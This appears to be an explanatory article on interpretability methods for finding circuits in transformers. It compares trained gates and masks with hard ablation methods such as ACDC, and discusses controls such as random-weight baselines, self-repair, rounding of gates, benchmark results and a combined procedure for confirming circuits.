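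Coarse masks can still pick out real abilities. When Cao and colleagues allowed only one mask per matrix, 72 in all, the search still reached high accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and on parsing, which means working out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. The rival probe's accuracy fell off sharply at around 20,000 bits. (These counts leave out the classifier on top, which trains in both methods.)

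Noise gates also block two shortcuts that zeroing components allows. One comes from layer normalisation, which amplifies the remaining components when others are zeroed. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits needed far more nodes to reach the same loss.

The other shortcut is cancellation. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition argues that in a large network one can get almost any result by ablating sets of important nodes whose effects cancel. If closed gates replace the heads' outputs with zeros, closing the gates on both heads of a cancelling pair doesn't hurt performance, but if they substitute independent noise, it does, because the noise makes the model's output less reliable.

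Both arguments favour noise gates in principle, but Bian and colleagues don't report the obvious test of running IBCircuit on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

### Random weights, shuffled masks and new data

Others have run that test with different masks. Cao and colleagues ran it on their randomised copies of BERT. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) trained masks on both the weights and the edges of two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, and on versions with random weights.

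| Task | Model | Score with trained weights | Score with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | BERT | 93.4 | 71.5 |
| Parsing | BERT | 86.9 | 39.8 |
| Telling 15 vowels apart | HuBERT | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| Telling 24 consonants apart | HuBERT | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Detecting fake speech | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

A high score is therefore weak evidence without the last column for comparison. On fake speech, masks on random weights did as well as masks on the trained model, so the trained model's score is not evidence of a learned mechanism. On vowels, masks alone raised a random network to 77.3%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

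Which part of the model is reset also matters. When Cao and colleagues reset BERT's encoder but kept its word embeddings, part-of-speech tagging fell only to 87.5, while parsing fell to 54.3. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the embeddings already contain most of what tagging needs. The trained encoder accounts for about 6 points in tagging and 33 in parsing. The surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers of the reset encoder, but in the trained encoder they were concentrated in particular layers, which were lowest for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for recognising names.

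Wei and colleagues argue that if the masks merely built networks out of noise, random models would do as well as trained ones, which they usually don't. This shows that the trained weights help, but not that the masks only find what is already there, because masks can also build new networks out of trained weights, which are more useful for this than random ones. The masked HuBERT did better on vowels than the intact model with a trained classifier on top (89.2% against 79.8%), so it was doing something the intact model wasn't. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest that training masks may adapt a model somewhat as fine-tuning does.

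One safeguard is to train the circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, as IBCircuit does. Zhang does the same for image classes in a vision transformer, because training on the true labels rewards a circuit for correcting the model. Zhang then shuffles each learned mask, keeping the number of nodes at each kind of location. The learned circuits agreed with their models on 89.4% to 90.2% of images, and the shuffled ones on at most 67.9%. Agreement therefore depends on which nodes the mask selects, as well as how many it selects at each kind of location. But this test does not distinguish a mechanism the model already used from one created by training the mask, because shuffling would break both.

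Zhang's restoration test comes closer to settling the question. It removes 70% of the model's weights, which badly damages performance on some classes, and then restores the removed weights that lie inside a class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92%. The masks had never been trained on a model with missing weights. If training them had produced a mechanism that worked only with the rest of the model held at its average, there would be little reason for its weights to matter so much when the rest of the model was still running.

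Testing on new data is the most familiar check. It can show that a mask has overfitted the training prompts, but not that the circuit uses a different rule from the model's if both rules give the same answers on the new data. In one of Drori's tasks, a sentence names two people and the model has to end it with "him" or "her", referring to the person named first. All the training prompts paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite pronoun to the one that fits the second name. The two rules give opposite answers when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori trained the masks 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender prompts.

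### Matching a circuit found by hand

Unlike all of these, the recovery test in IBCircuit compares the heads each method selects with those that earlier researchers identified by hand, which count as correct. For circuits of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the heads, Bian and colleagues count how many correct heads and how many other heads each method includes.

De Cao and colleagues object to judging an explanation by human annotations of which words matter. They argue that annotations show what people find plausible, and that a model may solve the task in another way. This objection is weaker against a circuit found by hand, because the circuit is based on experiments with the model itself. But those experiments can miss components, such as a backup head that does nothing until another head is removed.

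A method loses points for finding a head that the hand analysis missed. Suppose the real circuit has 25 heads and the hand analysis found 20 of them. A method that ranks the 25 real heads above all the others, but in random order, will have on average 16 of the hand-found heads in its top 20, and the other four will count as errors. A method that finds only the same 20 heads as the hand analysis will get a perfect score. Methods that patch components, as the hand analyses did, are more likely to miss the same heads than a method that trains all its gates together under noise. Part of IBCircuit's deficit on Greater-Than could therefore come from omissions in the hand analysis, but we can't tell from the recovery scores how much.

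The hand-found circuits still help show whether noise gates find existing mechanisms or build new ones. If training had built a new mechanism for choosing the name, that mechanism could have used many combinations of heads, and there would be no particular reason for it to include the ones other researchers had found by patching the intact model. The good recovery of those heads on the name task is therefore better evidence that noise gates find existing parts than a high logit difference is, even though a head missing from the hand-found list may still belong to the circuit.

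## How soft gates compare with hard ablation

The researchers who found those circuits by hand used hard interventions, which can also be automated without trained gates. The simplest method is to ablate one component at a time and leave the rest of the model intact, as Michel and colleagues did with attention heads. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, instead goes through the edges in sequence and permanently removes each one whose removal raises the loss by less than a set tolerance. It therefore tests later edges in a model that has already lost some.

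| Method | What it measures | Size of the job on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Damage from removing one component from the intact model | 144 tests for the heads |
| ACDC | Damage from removing one edge after earlier removals | 32,491 tests, one per edge |
| Trained gates | Which set of components gives the lowest loss plus penalty | 10,000 training batches in Li and Janson's runs |

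GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and nobody can test all 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of them. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, as is testing all 487,344 triples, though that takes longer. But heads can work together in larger groups. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three heads that write the correct name and eight that act as their backups. These eleven heads form one of nearly 10¹⁶ possible groups of that size.

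Gate training uses gradients instead of testing every group of components, but it still takes a lot of compute. With 60 runs per batch, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling uses 600,000 gated runs, each with a backward pass. It takes about as long as ACDC, as expected, since ACDC could test every edge on 18 prompts with the same number of runs. Mueller and colleagues ran neither exact edge-by-edge ablation nor uniform gradient sampling on their models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, because they found that the first takes too much time and the second too much memory.

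### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablating a single component can mislead when another can take over, as in the toy layer, where the second copy of head 1 does the same thing whether or not the first is ablated. A later component can also change its output in response to an ablation and offset part of the damage, which researchers call *self-repair*. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that the same happens with single heads in several families of models, although the repair is partial and varies from prompt to prompt. They traced some of it to the final layer normalisation.

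To get self-repair in the toy layer, replace the second copy with a backup head. It writes nothing while head 1 works, adds 2.7 to Mary's score when head 1's output is zero, and adds proportionally less when head 1's gate is partly open. Removing heads then raises the loss by these amounts:

| Removed | Two copies of head 1 | Head 1 and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| The copy or backup | 0.19 | 0.00 |
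| Both | 1.69 | 1.50 |

Discarding every head whose individual removal changes the metric by less than 0.25 would remove both heads in either column and lose the behaviour. ACDC with the same tolerance keeps one of them, because after removing the first head it tests the second with the first still missing. However, if it tests head 1 before the backup, it removes head 1 and keeps the backup, which does nothing in the intact model.

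The order can also change the size of the circuit. Suppose one head adds 3 to Mary's score and two others add 1.5 each. If ACDC starts with the large head, removing it raises the loss by 0.19, and ACDC then has to keep both small ones. If it starts with the small heads, removing the first raises the loss by 0.04 and removing the second raises it by another 0.15, so ACDC keeps only the large one. The two circuits have the same loss. ACDC also applies its tolerance to each removal rather than to the total. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would accept a thousand removals that each raise the loss by 0.0009, for a total increase of 0.9.

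Gates trained together tend to avoid these errors. The loss is twice as steep in the large head's gate as in either small head's gate, so a penalty will usually close the small heads' gates first. In the backup example, the loss doesn't depend on the backup's gate while head 1 is fully open, so a penalty of 0.1 per open gate closes the backup's gate. The slope for head 1 then grows from 0.05 to 0.55, so its gate stays open. ACDC does better with heads that cancel each other. It keeps both because removing either one alone changes the output, whereas ordinary gates may remove both.

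### From an open gate to an important component

An open gate is the outcome of an optimisation. To infer from it that the component matters to the model, one needs four premises:

1. Training found a setting of the gates close to the best one.
2. The value of a partly open gate is a guide to what full removal would do.
3. The behaviour survives when the experimenter turns the gates fully on or off.
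4. The components that suffice for the behaviour are the ones the intact model uses.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

### Whether training finds the best set

Gradient descent can stop at a setting that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. In the backup example, with a penalty of 0.1 per open gate, keeping only head 1 gives a total loss of 0.30, and keeping only the backup gives 0.36. But a run that reaches the backup-only setting stays there, because opening head 1's gate reduces the backup's output almost as fast as it adds signal. The gain is only 0.07 per unit of gate, less than the 0.1 penalty.

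Nobody can check a circuit in GPT-2 against the true optimum, but comparing it with other circuits gives some idea of its quality. On the name task, with counterfactual replacements, Li and Janson compared a circuit from uniform gradient sampling with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. The trained circuit was 0.191 nats from the full model, while the random ones averaged 4.264, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The trained circuit is far better than chance, but random circuits are easy to beat. Hard concrete gates did worse than uniform gradient sampling at every size, so their training must have missed the best circuits. There may be better circuits that neither method found.

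The best reply is that a circuit can be useful without being optimal, and that checking for the most likely errors takes little compute. Flipping each gate in turn takes 144 tests for GPT-2's heads. Swapping each head in a 20-head circuit with each head outside it takes another 2,480. Both kinds of test are worth running. In the backup example, no single flip lowers the total (opening head 1 as well raises it to 0.40), but swapping the backup for head 1 lowers it to 0.30.

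### A gate of 0.2 that carries the whole signal

Later layers can make a gate's value a very misleading measure of how much of a component the model needs. A gate of 0.2, for example, doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs about a fifth of the component.

Suppose a later component reads a stream of four numbers through a normalisation that divides them by their root mean square. The gated head writes (3, −3, 0, 0), the value that replaces its output is zero, and the rest of the circuit writes (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3).

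| Gate | Head's signal before normalisation | After normalisation | Share of the full signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.26 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the gate to 0.2 cuts its L1 penalty by 80% but reduces the signal by only a tenth, so training will tend to leave the gate low. An experimenter who then removes every head with a gate below 0.5 will remove the only head that carries the signal.

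A threshold in a later layer has the same effect, but more sharply. If the head outputs 3 and a later neuron fires at full strength whenever its input exceeds 0.5, the neuron fires at full strength for any gate value above 0.17. Real models contain such thresholds. In one circuit from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a head estimates how deeply a Python list is nested, and a later head turns this estimate into a nearly yes-or-no signal. The later head can do this because its softmax has an *attention sink*, a fixed alternative that absorbs the attention unless the depth signal is strong enough.

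Noise gates make the signal harder to recover, because amplifying it amplifies the noise too. At a gate of 0.2, the noise has 16 times the variance of the signal, and a single Gaussian number carries only 0.03 nats of information. But one gate usually covers a whole head. If all 64 numbers in a head's output repeat the same yes-or-no signal and each receives independent noise, a later component that adds them up still recovers the signal correctly 98% of the time.

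Uniform gradient sampling addresses part of this objection because it averages the slope over the whole range to estimate the effect of full removal. The average is correct even if the loss changes only between gate values of 0.15 and 0.20, but few draws land there. For an undecided edge, about 15 of the 60 runs in a batch have a partial gate, and on average fewer than one of those falls between these values. The estimate will therefore be noisy in the cases where a half-open gate is most misleading. Closing the gate completely and running the model avoids this problem but requires one more test per component.

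### Turning fractions into on and off

Rounding a gate down to zero removes whatever the component still contributed. Suppose training leaves 140 heads with gates at 0.02, and each would add 0.5 to Mary's lead if fully open. At a lead of 1.5, opening any one of them further reduces the loss by only about 0.09 per unit of gate, less than the penalty of 0.1 per unit. But together the heads supply 1.4 of the 1.5, so rounding all their gates to zero cuts Mary's probability from 0.82 to 0.52.

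Rounding up also changes the model. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put hard concrete gates on attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and single neurons at once, for a total of 55,465 trained numbers in GPT-2 small. They keep a component if its gate logit is above β·ln(0.1/1.1), or −1.58 with their settings. At that logit, the gate is non-zero in exactly half of its random draws, and its noise-free value is only 0.10. Rounding can therefore raise a component from a tenth of its strength to full strength. They also close every gate inside a block whose own gate is closed.

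How much this matters in practice depends on how many gates end up undecided. Uniform gradient sampling leaves few undecided, while hard concrete gates leave many. However, Li and Janson found that including or excluding the hard concrete edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 generally made no difference to performance, which suggests that most of the undecided edges weren't very important.

Gates that are always 0 or 1 don't need rounding, but training can still leave the wrong number of them open, as it sometimes did with the step-function masks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. One reason is that training minimises a combination of loss and circuit size, so it doesn't necessarily reach the target.

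The remedy is to search for the cut-off with hard ablation. A binary search takes 8 tests for 144 heads and 15 for GPT-2's 32,491 edges. It assumes that the loss falls steadily as the circuit grows, but Li and Janson point out that adding an edge can raise the loss, so it's worth trying some smaller sizes too. If the replacements are learned constants, they also need refitting. Li and Janson discard the constants trained alongside the gates, start again from the mean, and fit new ones to each finished circuit for 10,000 batches. They do this for every method they compare, so the gates gain no advantage from constants trained with them.

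### Sufficient for the task or used by the model

A circuit that passes these tests is sufficient for the behaviour, but the original model may not use it. Training the gates may have built the mechanism instead of finding it, as the experiments on random weights and nonsense tasks showed. Self-repair can also produce a misleading result, since the backup in the toy layer suffices on its own even though the intact layer never uses it.

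One check is to ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, this severely damaged performance on the tasks, even though the circuits were a tiny fraction of the nodes. The same check would show that the toy layer's backup is not normally in use, because removing it from the intact layer does no damage. But removing head 1, the correct head, also does little damage (0.06), because the backup takes over. Heavy damage is therefore good evidence that the model relies on the circuit, while light damage could mean either that the circuit is wrong or that it has a good backup. Checking each head's output in a normal run distinguishes the two cases, since the backup outputs nothing.

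Predicting something new about the full model is a harder test. The paper's circuit for closing lists chooses between one bracket and two by averaging an open-bracket signal over all earlier tokens. From this, the researchers predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and look flat. Both inputs caused the predicted mistakes, and the dilution effect appeared in the unpruned model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. If pruning had merely assembled a mechanism that answers the training prompts correctly, we would have little reason to expect it to predict the full model's errors.

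Evidence from outside the pruning experiment can also support its findings. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on interleaved sequences of vectors, with a label marking where each sequence resumes. Edge pruning found completely distinct circuits for predicting the first and second vectors after a label. The ability to predict the second vector also appeared much earlier in training than the ability to predict the first, and tests on unusual inputs indicated that only the first prediction relies on the label. The timing and the tests don't depend on masks, so they support the claim that the model itself has two mechanisms.

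### Matching the replacement in training and scoring

A comparison between methods is easiest to interpret when each method chooses its circuit with the same replacement that the scoring uses. The main comparisons differ in this respect:

| Comparison | Replacement used to choose the circuit | Replacement used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Janson, three of four tests | Mean, resampled or counterfactual | The same |
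| Li and Janson, fourth test | Learned constants for gates, counterfactual for ACDC and attribution patching | Learned constants |
| Mueller and colleagues | Counterfactual for the main versions, mean or learned constants for some others | Counterfactual |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Mean for the masks, gradient scores for the baseline | Mean |
| Haider and colleagues | Counterfactual, except for one method that uses zero | Counterfactual for their own circuits |

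The matched tests by Li and Janson are the clearest evidence that gates can beat ACDC. On the name task with counterfactuals, their 385-edge circuit had a loss 48% below that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. Both methods keep an edge if it lowers the loss by more than a set threshold, but ACDC usually needs a higher threshold to reach the same circuit size. Li and Janson attribute this to ACDC's coarser search.

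The mismatch in their fourth test was hard to avoid, because ACDC would have to refit the constants for every edge it considers removing, whereas gates and constants can train together. That is a real advantage of gates, but part of the gates' lead in this test may come from the mismatch.

The choice of replacement also affects how circuits found with gates compare with those found by hand. With learned constants, the best trained circuit had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found circuit of the same size on the name task, and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other replacements, trained circuits with *fewer* edges than the hand-found ones had losses 84% to 85% lower on the name task and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-found circuits were nearly right and that the other replacements raised their loss by introducing misleading values. Constants fitted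 to a circuit might also make up for some of what it lacks. But they can't make a bad circuit perform well, since random circuits on the name task still had a loss of 2.72 with fitted constants, against 0.18 for the trained one.

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) appeared at about the same time and also trains hard concrete gates on edges. Li and Janson compared it with their own simpler hard concrete version in Edge Pruning's test settings and found that the additional features of Edge Pruning gave it no advantage. Edge Pruning has since served mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

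### The benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues compared hard ablation, gradient estimates and gates on several models. For each circuit, they took the logit difference between two answers, subtracted its value when every component is ablated, and divided by the same quantity for the full model. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the model. They repeated this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and reported the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how reliably each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

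| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact ablation, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

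(All use counterfactual replacements. The integrated-gradients row is for the version that works on activations.)

Exact ablation did best on GPT-2 but far worse than attribution patching, its gradient-based estimate, everywhere else. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it tests each edge alone and, being slow, was run on fewer examples. But attribution patching also scores each edge alone, so that can't explain the gap. Fewer examples would make the scores noisier, but noise alone should push the result on the known circuit towards 0.5, not down to 0.28, so something else probably went wrong with exact ablation there.

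The gates only matched attribution patching on GPT-2 in the benchmark, whereas in Li and Janson's tests they beat it at every size. The benchmark's scoring explains at least part of the difference. It weights circuit sizes by the share of edges they cover, so circuits with under 2% of the model's edges make up only 2% of the range. A method that recovered none of the behaviour at those sizes would lose only about 0.02 from its score. Li and Janson's 385-edge circuit has 1.2% of GPT-2's edges, so the two papers mostly measured different things. Li and Janson's comparison is more relevant for someone who wants a circuit small enough to study by hand.

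Trained masks have since moved ahead on this benchmark, with the shared-budget gates of Arora and colleagues.

### Smaller circuits, at a price

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that training masks produced much smaller circuits, at every target loss, than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores. The masks had up to 256 tuning runs for each model and task, which may explain some of the difference. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, so the advantage may be larger or smaller in ordinary transformers.

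Haider and colleagues report smaller circuits on GPT-2 than earlier methods:

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | KL from full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Edge attribution patching | 19% | 0% | 2.447 | 0.000 |
| Names | Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| Names | Multi-granular gates | 76% | 50% | 0.466 | 0.958 |
| Pronouns | Edge attribution patching | 26% | 0% | 0.148 | 0.903 |
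| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72% | 0% | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| Pronouns | Multi-granular gates | 78% | 75% | 0.337 | 0.984 |
| Greater-Than | Edge attribution patching | 22% | 0% | 0.086 | 0.971 |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 0.044 | 0.970 |
| Greater-Than | Multi-granular gates | 94% | 50% | 0.048 | 0.992 |

The circuits are smaller when measured in heads and blocks, but they match the model's behavior less closely than Edge Pruning's on all three tasks. The divergence is about three times as large on the names task and five times as large on the pronouns task. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it only measures whether the right answer beats the wrong one. The training loss also rewards a margin between those answers, which can make the circuit behave less like the full model.

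Counting whole heads and blocks favours the new method too. A head counts as removed by an edge method only if it is cut off from the rest of the circuit, and most edge methods do little to encourage cuts that isolate whole heads. Haider and colleagues also tested DiscoGP, which trains masks on edges and weights, but warn that the comparison is limited because DiscoGP replaces what it removes with zeros.

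The savings in computation are easier to accept. Training the node gates took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory, against 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning. Edge attribution patching took only 21 seconds but needed 72.8 GB, because the version tested loads the whole dataset as one batch. Gating nodes instead of edges also made it possible to run the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a single 40 GB GPU, though there are no Llama results for the other methods to compare with.

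### Gates to propose, ablation to confirm

Gates are good at searching through combinations, and hard ablation is good at testing a particular one. A procedure that uses both might go as follows:

1. Set aside some prompts for testing, and choose at least two replacement values. Counterfactuals alone can miss part of a circuit. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them overlooks the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation reveals it.
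2. Train the gates from an open start with several seeds and penalties, and rank the components by how consistently their gates stay open.
3. Close the low-ranked gates completely, and search for the smallest circuit that meets a target loss on the test prompts.
4. Flip each component in and out of the circuit, then try exchanging components inside it for ones outside.
5. Ablate the circuit in the intact model, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size. If the damage is small, look for heads outside the circuit whose output changes in response, and ablate those as well.
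6. Use the circuit to predict a mistake that the intact model should make, and check whether it does.

For the heads of GPT-2 small and a circuit of 20 heads, steps 3 and 4 take about 2,600 hard ablations, each over a set of prompts.

Ablating every head on its own is also useful, because disagreements with the gates suggest what to test next. If a head's gate stays open but removing the head alone does nothing, another head probably does the same job or takes over when the first is removed, and ablating pairs of heads should find it. If removing a head does a lot of damage but its gate is nearly closed, a later layer may be amplifying what gets through, and closing the gate fully will show whether it is. The head may also cancel another head whose gate closed at the same time. In that case, reopening either gate alone will change the output, and reopening both will restore it.
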